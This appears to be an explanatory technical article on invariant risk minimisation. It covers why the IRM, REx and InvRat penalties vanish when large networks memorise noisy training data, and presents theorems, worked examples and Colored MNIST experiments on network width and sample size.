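# Overfitting and spurious features when invariant risk minimisation is applied to large neural networks

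## What does invariant risk minimisation ask of a model?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a way of training a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that it stays accurate on a source not used in training. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* because ordinary training picks up any pattern that lowers the error on the training data, including patterns that hold only in that data. IRM adds a penalty on patterns whose link to the right answer changes from source to source. But in a network large enough to memorise its training data, the penalty can fall to zero while the network still relies on those patterns.

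### Cows, camels and environments

Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most of camels show desert. A network can therefore score well in training by sorting green landscapes from beige ones, and it will then misclassify an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. Arjovsky and colleagues present this as a thought experiment, but a real image recogniser did fail on cows at the beach, according to a 2018 report by Beery and colleagues cited in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020).

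An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a camera or a country. Suppose 80% of the cows in pictures from one country stand on grass, compared with 90% in pictures from another. Grass predicts "cow" in both countries, but not equally well, and IRM uses that difference. Grass is a spurious feature, which is a property of the input that predicts the label in training but whose relation to the label changes between environments. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, because its relation to the label is the same in every environment.

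The usual training method ignores the clue. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools the data from all environments and minimises the average loss, which works well when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution testing uses an environment that differs from the training ones. The goal there is a low loss even in the worst environment that might turn up:

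$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $R^e(f)$ is its risk (expected loss) in environment $e$, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ is a large set of environments, most of which nobody has sampled.

Arjovsky and colleagues give a small regression problem that puts numbers on this. A variable $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ in turn causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

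The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regressing on both variables gives coefficients of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ for $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ for $X_2$. These are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. ERM on the pooled data therefore puts nearly all its weight on $X_2$. If something in a later environment sets $X_2$ to a million, the prediction also becomes very large.

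### The two-level problem

IRM splits the model in two. A feature extractor $\Phi$ turns the input into a representation, and a classifier $w$ turns the representation into a prediction, so that $w \circ \Phi$ is the whole model. The problem is then:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

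$\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments, and $\bar{w}$ is any classifier that takes the output of $\Phi$ as input. The sum on the left is essentially the ERM objective. The constraint on the right is new, and one can test it by freezing $\Phi$, retraining the classifier on one environment alone, and checking whether the risk there falls. If the risk does not fall in any training environment, the shared $w$ was already optimal in all of them. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) write the same condition as an inequality, $R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi)$ for every $\bar{w}$ and every training environment.

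In the animal example, suppose that camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass, and that both animals are equally common. A representation that keeps only the background fails the test, because the best classifier given grass assigns cow a probability of 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. A representation that keeps only the shape passes. One that discards all information also passes, because a coin toss is then the best classifier in both countries, but its high loss in the first term rules it out.

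The risks in this formula are expectations over whole distributions. In practice, each environment provides only a finite sample, so the average loss on that sample replaces $R^e$.

### From the constraint to IRMv1

Each constraint contains an optimisation of its own, which makes the problem very hard to solve for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues derive a practical version, IRMv1. They begin by trading the constraint for a penalty:

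$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e)$$

$\mathbb{D}$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much invariance counts against a good fit.

The obvious choice for $\mathbb{D}$ is the squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier for $e$, and it behaves badly. Take the regression problem again, with the representation $(X_1, cX_2)$, where $c$ controls how much of the spurious variable gets through. As $c$ shrinks, the best classifier compensates with a second coefficient that grows like $1/c$. The distance blows up right next to $c = 0$, which is where the invariant solution lies. For a linear classifier with squared loss, it is better to measure how badly $w$ violates the equations that define the least-squares optimum:

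$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}(w,\Phi,e) = \left\| \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]\, w - \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\big] \right\|^2$$

This is a smooth function of $c$ with its zero at $c = 0$. The vector inside the norm is half the gradient of the squared error with respect to $w$, so the penalty effectively measures the slope of the error at $w$. If that slope is zero and the loss is convex in $w$, $w$ is optimal.

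Training could still drive the penalty towards zero just by rescaling. Replacing $\Phi$ by $\gamma\Phi$ and $w$ by $w/\gamma$, with $0<\gamma<1$, leaves every prediction the same but multiplies the gradient by $\gamma$ and the penalty by $\gamma^2$. Fixing $w$ at a non-zero value prevents this without reducing expressive power, because the feature extractor can carry out any invertible transformation that the classifier would otherwise have performed.

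The fixed value can even be the number 1. Write a linear model as a single vector $v = \Phi^\top w$. For convex, differentiable risks, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that $v$ splits into a representation and a classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if

$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every } e$$

The left-hand side is the derivative of $R^e(s \cdot v)$ with respect to a scalar $s$, taken at $s = 1$. The whole test thus comes down to whether scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would lower the risk in any environment. A one-dimensional representation with the classifier fixed at 1.0 is enough to check that, and $\Phi$ becomes the entire model. With the gradient written for a general loss, the result is IRMv1:

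$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

The proof covers linear models, so extending it to neural networks is an extrapolation. Arjovsky and colleagues leave open whether some non-invariant models could keep both terms of the objective small. Later work on larger networks often keeps a real last layer and takes the gradient with respect to all of its weights. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2022) and *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) both do this.

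Two related methods keep the structure of loss plus penalty and change the penalty. Risk extrapolation (REx), in the form that Krueger and colleagues found simplest and most stable, uses the variance of the risks across the $m$ training environments:

$$\text{REx penalty} = \mathrm{Var}\big(R^1, \dots, R^m\big)$$

A model that relies on grass does better where grass is a more reliable sign, so its risk differs between environments. Risk can also differ because one environment is noisier than another, and Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that REx performs poorly in that case.

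The other method, InvRat, comes from work on text. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, wanted to pick out the words in a beer review that justify its score for smell, without also picking up remarks on taste that tend to go along with it. They train two predictors on the selected words, one of which also receives the environment as an input. If knowing the environment helps, something spurious is in the selection. In the notation used here, the penalty is the gap between the shared classifier and the best classifier for each environment:

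$$\text{InvRat penalty} = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big[ R^e(w \circ \Phi) - \min_{w_e} R^e(w_e \circ \Phi) \Big]$$

Zhou and colleagues show that IRMv1 is a first-order approximation to this gap. If each environment's own classifier starts at $w$, one small gradient step lowers that environment's risk by an amount proportional to the squared norm of the gradient.

### Colored MNIST

Most experiments on IRM and overfitting use a dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They build each environment as follows:

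1. Give the image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the label the model has to predict.
3. Pick the colour that goes with the final label (green for 0, red for 1), then switch it with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

Each training environment holds 25,000 images of 14 by 14 pixels with two colour channels, according to *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022).

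A model that reads digits perfectly recovers the preliminary label, which matches the final one 75% of the time, so it scores 75% in every environment. No model that uses shape alone can expect to do better. A model that uses colour alone scores 80% and 90% in the two training environments, 85% on average, and 10% in the test environment. Adding shape to colour would not raise its training accuracy, because when the two cues disagree, colour is right more often. Even in the first environment, only colour is right in 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 of cases, and only shape is right in 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. The label noise makes the task hard, since without it shape would predict the label perfectly and ERM would favour learning it.

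With the same numbers, ERM selects the colour rule, while the penalties favour the shape rule. Fitted to the pooled data, the colour rule gives probability 0.85 to the label that matches the colour and has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.42. The shape rule gives probability 0.75 and has a loss of 0.56. But the colour rule is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. Its derivative with respect to the scalar $w$ is +0.087 in the first and −0.087 in the second, and the squares add up to about 0.015. For the shape rule, both derivatives and the variance of the risks are zero. Because 0.015 is tiny, $\lambda$ must be large. If these are the only two rules available, IRMv1 favours shape once $\lambda$ exceeds about 19, and Zhou and colleagues set it to 10,000.

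Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on this task, ten times per method, with these accuracies (in per cent, with standard deviations):

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |

The greyscale model is an oracle, meaning a model trained with ERM on data with the spurious feature removed. It serves only as an upper reference, because in a real task nobody knows in advance which feature to remove. IRM came within about six points of it. ERM reached 87.4%, but colour and shape together can account for only about 85%, so the network had probably begun to memorise noisy labels.

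Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues used test data to select their IRM model. They tried random hyperparameters and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments. The 66.9% is therefore evidence that IRMv1 can reach a nearly invariant model, but much weaker evidence that someone without test data would find it. Results are worse when models are selected without test data. On the version of Colored MNIST in DomainBed, a suite for comparing such methods, Krueger and colleagues report 52.0% for ERM, 51.8% for IRM and 52.1% for REx, with models chosen on held-out data from the training environments.

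### Three harder image benchmarks

Full Colored MNIST extends the task to ten classes, one for each digit, with 20% label noise. Colour agrees with the label 99.9% of the time in one training environment, 70% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

Each CifarMnist image combines a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, with an MNIST digit. The photograph is the invariant feature and the digit is the spurious one. The correlations are again 0.999 and 0.7 in training and 0.1 in testing, with 10% label noise.

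ColoredObject places objects from eight classes, cut out of MSCOCO photographs, on coloured backgrounds. It uses the same three correlations, and the background is the spurious feature. Lin and colleagues report 10% label noise and Zhou and colleagues report 5%, so their scores may not be directly comparable.

With a correlation of 0.999, only one image in a thousand contradicts the spurious feature, so almost all the counterexamples must come from the second training environment. These last two benchmarks also use a much larger model, ResNet-18, a standard image network with over ten million parameters.

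### Networks that can memorise

A network is overparameterised when it has enough parameters to fit every training example, including the wrongly labelled ones. Zhou and colleagues use the rougher criterion of having far more parameters than training examples. Even their fully connected network for Colored MNIST meets this criterion at a width of 390 units, with about 305,000 weights for 50,000 images. Interpolation means actually fitting the training data perfectly, which on Colored MNIST would require reproducing about 12,500 labels that contradict the digit's shape.

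Under ERM this often does no harm if the test data resemble the training data. Large networks are easier to train than small ones, which can get stuck in poor solutions, and they often generalise better. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, increasing the width from 64 to 640 units raised the oracle's test accuracy on Colored MNIST from 72.6% to 74.5%, but lowered it on Full Colored MNIST from 76.4% to 75.7%. The Full Colored MNIST result is a mild test, because the oracle's training accuracy there never reached 80% and so was far from interpolation.

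In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues expected overparameterisation to strengthen the case for IRM. They argued that standard training selects the simplest solution with zero training error, and that spurious features are often simpler to detect than the real ones. For example, a large patch of green is easier to find than a cow. They hoped that a method based on invariance could correct this bias towards simplicity when data are scarce and networks are large.

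## Why does the penalty vanish when a network memorises its training data?

An invariance penalty measures how much a different classifier could improve on the shared one in a single environment. Once a network fits every training label with zero loss, no classifier can improve on it in any environment. The penalty is then zero, whether the network identifies an animal by its shape or by the grass behind it.

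### Zero loss satisfies the constraint

Lin and colleagues prove this from two assumptions. There are finitely many training environments with finitely many examples in each, and the model is large enough to reach zero risk in all of them at once. They also take risks to be non-negative, which is true of squared error and of the cross-entropy of class labels. Let $\bar\Phi$ and $\bar w$ be the feature extractor and classifier of a model with zero risk in every training environment. The proof of their Proposition 1 then runs as follows:

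1. Freeze $\bar\Phi$ and replace $\bar w$ with any other classifier. The new risk in each environment is zero or more, so it is no lower than before.
2. The classifier $\bar w$ is therefore optimal in every training environment, which is exactly what the IRM constraint requires.
3. The sum of the risks is zero, and no model can have a lower sum. The memorising model therefore solves the IRM problem.
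4. Any model with a positive risk in some environment has a larger sum, so it is not a solution even if it meets the constraint.

IRM and ERM therefore have the same solutions, namely all models with zero training loss. This argument holds whatever features $\bar\Phi$ extracts.

Two networks that memorise the Colored MNIST training data can differ widely in test accuracy. One could classify by colour and memorise the exceptions, which number about 5,000 in the first training environment and 2,500 in the second. Another could classify by shape and memorise about 12,500 exceptions across the two environments. Both would have zero training loss and zero penalty. If the memorised exceptions don't affect predictions on new images, the first network would be about 10% accurate in the test environment and the second about 75%.

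The same conclusion holds for IRMv1, which replaces the constraint with a penalty on the squared gradient of each environment's risk with respect to the classifier. Risk cannot be negative, so a risk of zero is a minimum, and the gradient there must be zero. When the risk is zero in every environment, the whole IRMv1 objective is therefore zero for every value of $\lambda$. This is Lin and colleagues' Corollary 1, which adds only the assumption that the risk is differentiable.

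For the two related methods, it is enough to put zeros into the penalties:

$$\text{REx: } \mathrm{Var}(0, \dots, 0) = 0, \qquad \text{InvRat: } \sum_{e} \Big[\, 0 - \min_{w_e} R^e(w_e \circ \bar\Phi) \Big] = \sum_e [\,0 - 0\,] = 0$$

The minimum in the InvRat penalty is zero because it cannot be negative and $\bar w$ already attains zero.

No model can reach zero loss over the full distribution of Colored MNIST, because an image contains no information about whether its label was one of those flipped at random. In a finite sample, however, each image differs from the others in a few pixels, and a large network can use those differences to memorise each image's label.

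### Losses that are small but not zero

Cross-entropy reaches zero only when a network gives probability 1 to every label, which would take infinitely large outputs. Real networks only approach that point. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, bound the IRMv1 penalty for this case. Let $L_\Phi$ be the fastest rate at which the slope of any environment's risk can change as the scalar classifier $w$ changes. If the training risks add up to at most $\delta$, their Theorem 3.1 gives

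$$\left| \nabla_w R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right|^2 \le 2 L_\Phi\, \delta \quad \text{for every training environment } e$$

The bound follows from taking one gradient step of size $1/L_\Phi$. Because the gradient changes at a rate of at most $L_\Phi$, the step lowers the risk by at least the squared gradient divided by $2L_\Phi$. The risk starts at $\delta$ or less and cannot go below zero, so it can fall by at most $\delta$. The squared gradient is therefore at most $2L_\Phi\delta$.

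The constant $L_\Phi$ depends on the feature extractor and grows with the size of the network's outputs. A small risk therefore guarantees a small penalty only if the product $L_\Phi\delta$ is small too. The logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy for two classes, makes it possible to check this directly. Suppose the network classifies every training example correctly with margin $m$, meaning that the log-odds it gives to the correct label are $m$. Multiplying its outputs by $w$ makes the loss $\log(1+e^{-wm})$. The derivative at $w=1$ is $-m\,\sigma(-m)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, so the penalty in each environment is

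$$\big( m\,\sigma(-m) \big)^2$$

Here $L_\Phi = m^2/4$. The table applies the bound to a single environment, with $\delta$ equal to that environment's risk.

| Margin | Probability of the correct label | Loss | Penalty | Penalty × 10,000 | Bound on the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.072 | 723 | 0.157 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.0011 | 11 | 0.084 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.0000002 | 0.002 | 0.0023 |

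At a margin of 10, the penalty adds only 0.002 to the objective even with a weight of 10,000, whereas the much looser general bound would allow it to add 23. The ideal shape rule on Colored MNIST has a loss of 0.56 in each environment. With the same weight, a memorising network has a lower objective once its margin exceeds about 6.8, where it gives each training label a probability of 99.9%. Raising the weight to 100,000 increases the required margin only to about 8.1, because the penalty falls exponentially as the margin grows.

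The other penalties shrink at different rates. Lin and colleagues show that if no environment's risk exceeds $\epsilon$, the REx penalty is at most $\epsilon^2$. The InvRat gap in each environment can be as large as the risk there, but no larger. At a margin of 10, a classifier that scales up the outputs can remove nearly all the remaining loss, so the gap is about 0.000045. Multiplied by a weight of 10,000, the gap becomes 0.45, and adding the loss still gives a total below 0.56. InvRat therefore works up to a larger margin than IRMv1 in this example, but it also fails once the margin is large enough.

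Yoshida and Slavakis's theorem does not require memorisation. They point out that a low loss, and with it a misleadingly small penalty, can also come from a spurious feature that works well in every training environment, if those environments are too similar. Suppose colour matched the label in 99.9% of images in one environment and 99.8% in the other. A rule fitted to the pooled data using colour alone would have a loss of about 0.011 and a penalty of about 0.00001 in each environment. With a penalty weight of 10,000, the total would be about 0.12, well below the shape rule's 0.56, even with unlimited data.

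### More features than examples

Linear regression makes it possible to count how many features memorisation takes. Zhou and colleagues study two training environments, $e_1$ and $e_2$, in which the label and three kinds of feature arise as follows:

$$y^e = \gamma^\top x^e_{\text{inv}} + \epsilon_{\text{inv}}, \qquad x^e_{s} = y^e \mathbf{1} + \alpha^e \circ \epsilon_s, \qquad x^e_r = \epsilon_r$$

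The invariant features $x_{\text{inv}}$ determine the label up to some noise, with the same coefficients $\gamma$ in every environment. Each spurious feature in $x_s$ is a copy of the label plus noise, and the amount of noise, set by $\alpha^e$, depends on the environment. The random features $x_r$ are pure noise. There are $d_{\text{inv}}$ invariant, $d_s$ spurious and $d_r$ random features, and environments $e_1$ and $e_2$ have $n_{e_1}$ and $n_{e_2}$ examples.

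In this model, $\Phi$ is a list of zeros and ones that switches each feature off or on. $\hat L(\Phi)$ is the objective, including the penalty, after training the weights on the features that are on. IRM finds the right features only if $\hat L$ is lower for the invariant set than for every other set. Zhou and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows that this fails when there are more features than examples:

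$$d_{\text{inv}} + d_s + d_r > n_{e_1} + n_{e_2} \quad \Rightarrow \quad \hat L(\Phi_{\text{all}}) = 0 \le \hat L(\Phi_{\text{inv}})$$

Their Corollary 1 describes a worse case, in which the model switches off every invariant feature:

$$d_s + d_r > n_{e_1} + n_{e_2} \quad \Rightarrow \quad \hat L(\Phi_{\text{sr}}) = 0 \le \hat L(\Phi_{\text{inv}})$$

$\Phi_{\text{all}}$ keeps all the features, and $\Phi_{\text{sr}}$ keeps only the spurious and random ones. Both results come from counting equations and unknowns. Fitting $n$ examples exactly with a linear model means solving $n$ equations, with one unknown weight for each feature. If there are enough features that do not duplicate one another, a solution exists. That solution makes every error zero, so the penalty is zero too.

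The smallest case has one example per environment, one spurious feature $s$ and one random feature $r$:

| Environment | $y$ | $s$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Second | −1 | −0.7 | 0.4 |

A model without an intercept has to satisfy $1.2a + 0.5b = 1$ and $-0.7a + 0.4b = -1$. The solution is $a \approx 1.084$ and $b \approx -0.602$, which fits both examples exactly. Squared error is zero in each environment, so no retraining on one environment can help, and IRMv1, REx and InvRat all give a penalty of zero. Now change $s$ in the first example from 1.2 to −1.2 and leave the label at 1, as a new environment might. The prediction falls from 1 to about −1.6. (Two weights are enough for two examples, so the condition of strictly more features than examples asks for slightly more than an exact fit needs.)

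Neither result depends on how the environments differ. By contrast, Arjovsky and colleagues prove for linear models with unlimited data that invariance across enough sufficiently varied training environments carries over to all environments. The conditions in their theorem use true averages over each distribution. A model that fits the sample exactly satisfies the same equations with sample averages, however varied the environments are. In Zhou and colleagues' setting, adding environments helps only if it brings the number of examples up to the number of features.

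Du and Banerjee, in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, prove the failure result again for a slightly more general model. They report errors in a different theorem by Zhou and colleagues, on how many samples a sparse version of IRM needs, but those errors do not affect the failure result. They also interpret the features as the outputs of a deep network's last hidden layer. Taken literally, this interpretation makes the condition hard to meet. The network of width 390 that Zhou and colleagues trained on Colored MNIST passes 390 features to its last layer, far fewer than the 50,000 training images. Such a network has to memorise in the feature extractor, where the linear count does not apply but Lin and colleagues' argument does.

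### What label noise changes

In Zhou and colleagues' results, the memorising model's objective is less than or equal to that of a model using the invariant features. When it is strictly lower, the reason is usually label noise. If the invariant features determined the label exactly, a model using only them could also reach zero loss, and the two models would have the same objective value. With noise, the true invariant rule makes errors that more training on the underlying relation cannot remove.

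The two-example case shows this if we add an invariant feature with a true coefficient of 1 and values of 0.8 and −0.9. The labels are 1 and −1, and noise accounts for the difference. The true rule then has squared errors of 0.04 and 0.01, while the model built on $s$ and $r$ has no error. The true rule also has a positive penalty, because the best coefficient is 1.25 for the first example alone and 1.11 for the second alone. The two squared derivatives add up to about 0.13, so a penalty weight of 10,000 adds more than 1,300 to the correct model's objective and nothing to the wrong model's.

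Larger samples shrink this effect but do not remove it. The ideal shape rule on Colored MNIST has zero penalty over the full distribution. In a sample of 25,000 images, the share of flipped labels differs slightly from 25% by chance, so the expected penalty is about 0.000009. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, this adds 0.09 per environment to the loss of 0.56. With 5,000 images per environment, it would add about 0.45. Increasing $\lambda$ therefore raises the objective for the invariant rule, while the penalty is almost zero for a network that has memorised the data with large margins.

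Despite the label noise, a network given greyscale images could also reach zero training loss by memorising the flipped labels, because the images still differ in shape. A model that has learned only the real relation between digits and labels has 75% accuracy, so its training loss is higher. This leaves open whether a network that fits noisy labels perfectly can still be invariant.

### Overparameterised problems without noise

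Arjovsky and colleagues discussed overparameterisation in their original paper, but mainly for problems without label noise. If some model can reach zero error in every environment, they reasoned, then it makes sense to aim for zero training error, although data from many environments may be necessary. To illustrate the bias of training towards simple solutions, they gave an example in which a vector $X_1$ determines the label and the label determines a second vector $X_2$:

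$$Y = 10^6\, \alpha_1^\top X_1, \qquad X_2 = 10^6\, e\, Y \alpha_2$$

$\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are fixed unit vectors, $e$ is 1 in one training environment and 10 in the other, and there are $n$ examples with $2n$ input dimensions. The coefficients needed to predict $Y$ are about a million for $X_1$ and only about a millionth for $X_2$, but the correct coefficient for $X_2$ is ten times smaller in the second environment. Arjovsky and colleagues argued that ordinary training would exploit $X_2$, and that a method based on invariance should discard it and find the stable relation between $X_1$ and $Y$.

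The IRM penalty is zero for any model that fits the training data perfectly, even one that relies on the unstable feature $X_2$. If $X_1$ has $n$ dimensions and its $n$ observed values are linearly independent, its coefficients can correct the errors left by any weight on $X_2$. Every weight on $X_2$ therefore allows a perfect fit with zero penalty, and the penalty cannot help choose between these fits. It would still detect that $X_2$ is unstable if the model used only $X_2$, because no single coefficient fits both environments.

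Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), comes closer to identifying the problem. It suggests that the choice among many zero-error solutions is probably the main reason large models pick up spurious features. The thesis proposes that invariance can help when the spurious relation takes less data to estimate than the real one, since a method could then detect that the spurious relation varies between environments and drop it. It acknowledges that the theory relies on conditional expectations and so assumes enough data in each environment, and it leaves open how to adapt the theory to finite samples. Lin and colleagues' proposition shows what goes wrong when sample averages replace those expectations in the IRM problem and the model is large enough.

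### Which solution does training reach?

The theorems of Lin and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues concern the lowest value of the objective. They show that the objective allows bad solutions and that, in the noisy case, these solutions achieve a lower objective value than the ideal invariant rule. They do not show that training finds these solutions. Models with zero training loss can include both good and bad ones. Which one a training run approaches depends on the starting weights, the optimiser and when training stops, and the run may end before the network has memorised much.

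A strong penalty might also keep the network from reaching memorisation. A network that outputs zero for every image has a penalty of zero and a logistic loss of 0.69. If all its margins rise together, the penalty climbs to a peak of 0.078 at a margin of about 1.28 before it falls. With a weight of 10,000, the peak is about 775, a barrier that gradient descent would not normally climb.

The network could avoid the barrier by memorising one image at a time. In an environment with 25,000 images, raising the margin of a single image changes the average derivative by at most 0.28/25,000. After squaring and weighting, the penalty stays below about 0.0000013. The loss falls by up to 0.000028, and the total objective decreases throughout. The network could then repeat this with the next image. Actual training doesn't work this way, because no real network can change its output for one image without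 affecting others, but the calculation shows that the penalty need not stop memorisation.

The theorems leave out two training details that have opposite effects. Lin and colleagues trained their Colored MNIST networks for 1,500 steps and switched on the penalty only at step 200, so the networks had time to learn the colours first through ordinary training. They also used weight decay, which discourages large weights and therefore very large margins.

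## Do trained networks show this, and how does it depend on size and data?

Most of the evidence on whether training reaches these bad solutions comes from Colored MNIST. Researchers can vary the size of the network and the number of images, and can change the colour of a test image without changing the digit.

### The penalty during ordinary training

Lin and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST with ERM and computed the REx penalty as training went on, without adding it to the loss. They also tracked what they call the non-invariant indicator, the percentage of test images whose predicted class changes when the colour changes:

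$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{test}}} \sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{test}}} \mathbf{1}\Big[ f(x_i^{\text{inv}}, x_i^{s}) \neq f(x_i^{\text{inv}}, \bar{x}_i^{s}) \Big]$$

Here $x_i^{\text{inv}}$ is the shape of the digit, $x_i^s$ is its colour and $\bar{x}_i^s$ is the other colour. The indicator is 0% for a network that ignores colour and 100% for one that uses only colour. It counts only changes in the predicted class, so a network whose confidence shifts with colour can still score 0%.

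The networks had widths from 64 to 1,024 units and learned from 10,000 or 20,000 images. The REx penalty and the indicator were both low at the start, because an untrained network has not learned to use colour. Both then rose quickly as the networks learned the colours. For comparison, a rule based on colour alone has a REx penalty of about 0.0075. Next the networks learned some of the shapes, and the indicator fell and levelled off at 60–70%. The penalty kept falling almost to zero, and did so sooner in wider networks and with fewer images. When Lin and colleagues measured the IRMv1 penalty instead, with 5,000 and 10,000 images, it also vanished, and the indicator ended at 70–80%.

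The pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. A network that follows colour on 70% of test images and guesses on the rest would score 22%, but Lin and colleagues elsewhere report 18.2% for ERM with 10,000 images. The two sets of runs probably differed in some setting. For instance, the plots of the indicator extend to 3,000 steps, while the standard runs stopped at 1,500.

### Training against the penalty

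ERM does not minimise the penalty, so a network trained to minimise it might behave differently. Lin and colleagues therefore tracked the same two measures under IRMv1, REx and InvRat, again with 10,000 and 20,000 images. All three penalties fell to about zero, while the indicator ended at 20–40%. The networks used colour less than under ERM, but they still used it after the penalty no longer detected it.

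With 10,000 images and the usual settings, training with IRMv1 ended at 86.4% training accuracy, so the networks had not memorised every image and the loss was well above zero. The theorems about zero loss do not cover this case, but partial memorisation can be enough to remove the penalty.

Suppose the 10,000 images are split equally between the two environments. Colour matches the label in 4,000 of the 5,000 images in the first and 4,500 in the second. A network could follow colour and memorise 500 of the 1,000 exceptions in the first environment, which would make it right 90% of the time in both. If it gave each of its predictions a probability of 0.9, rescaling its outputs would not lower the loss in either environment, and the two losses would be equal, so the IRMv1 and REx penalties would both be zero. The loss would be 0.33, compared with 0.56 for the ideal shape rule. With 50,000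 images, the network would have to memorise 2,500 exceptions to do the same, so this solution is easier to reach with a smaller dataset. Whether the trained networks did exactly this is unknown.

### Fewer images

Lin and colleagues then kept the width at 390 units and reduced the number of training images. These are the test accuracies in per cent:

| Training images | 50,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
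|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 72.5 | 71.6 | 70.2 | 69.5 | 68.1 | 67.0 | 64.2 |
| REx | 69.1 | 69.1 | 66.9 | 63.4 | 56.5 | 43.2 | 32.6 |
| IRMv1 | 67.5 | 65.3 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 49.5 | 35.6 | 26.2 |
| InvRat | 66.4 | 66.6 | 61.1 | 57.3 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 25.4 |
| ERM | 10.8 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 13.6 | 16.2 | 18.2 | 21.0 |

The oracle also has less data to learn from and the same share of wrong labels, but it loses only 8 points, while IRMv1 and InvRat lose 41 and REx loses 37. Most of the decline in these three methods must therefore come from the spurious feature rather than from difficulty in reading digits. IRMv1 loses 4 points when the number of images falls from 50,000 to 30,000, but 23 when it falls from 20,000 to 10,000. With 5,000 images, it scores only 5 points above ERM and far below the 50% expected from guessing.

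ERM does better with less training data, probably because it memorises noisy labels rather than because it learns shapes better. Memorising these labels makes a network's predictions on new images more random, and randomness raises the accuracy of a model that would otherwise be wrong nine times out of ten.

One weakness of the comparison is that Lin and colleagues used the same weight decay, 1,500 steps and penalty weight of 10,000 in every run. The width of 390 and a weight decay close to theirs come from the original IRM experiment, which selected them through a random search over 50 trials, according to *Fishr* (2021), a paper that introduces another invariance penalty. That search drew widths between 64 and 511, as *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports, and used all 50,000 images. Some of the drop may therefore come from applying settings chosen for a large sample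 to a small one. The penalty weight is unlikely to be the cause, because Lin and colleagues found that it made little difference above 1,000.

### Wider networks

Increasing the width has a similar effect when data are scarce. With 10,000 images, Lin and colleagues found that the accuracy of REx fell from 55.2% at a width of 64 to 32.4% at 1,024.

Zhou and colleagues varied the width with 50,000 images, on both Colored MNIST and the ten-class Full Colored MNIST. Test accuracies are again in per cent:

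| Width | 64 | 160 | 256 | 390 | 512 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Colored MNIST** | | | | | | |
| Oracle | 72.6 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| IRMv1 | 59.8 | 68.5 | 66.1 | 63.2 | 61.9 | 60.2 |
| REx | 58.4 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 68.8 | 62.4 | 59.1 |
| ERM | 14.9 | 20.2 | 21.3 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 22.6 |
| **Full Colored MNIST** | | | | | | |
| IRMv1 | 56.4 | 63.4 | 65.0 | 60.6 | 59.8 | 57.5 |
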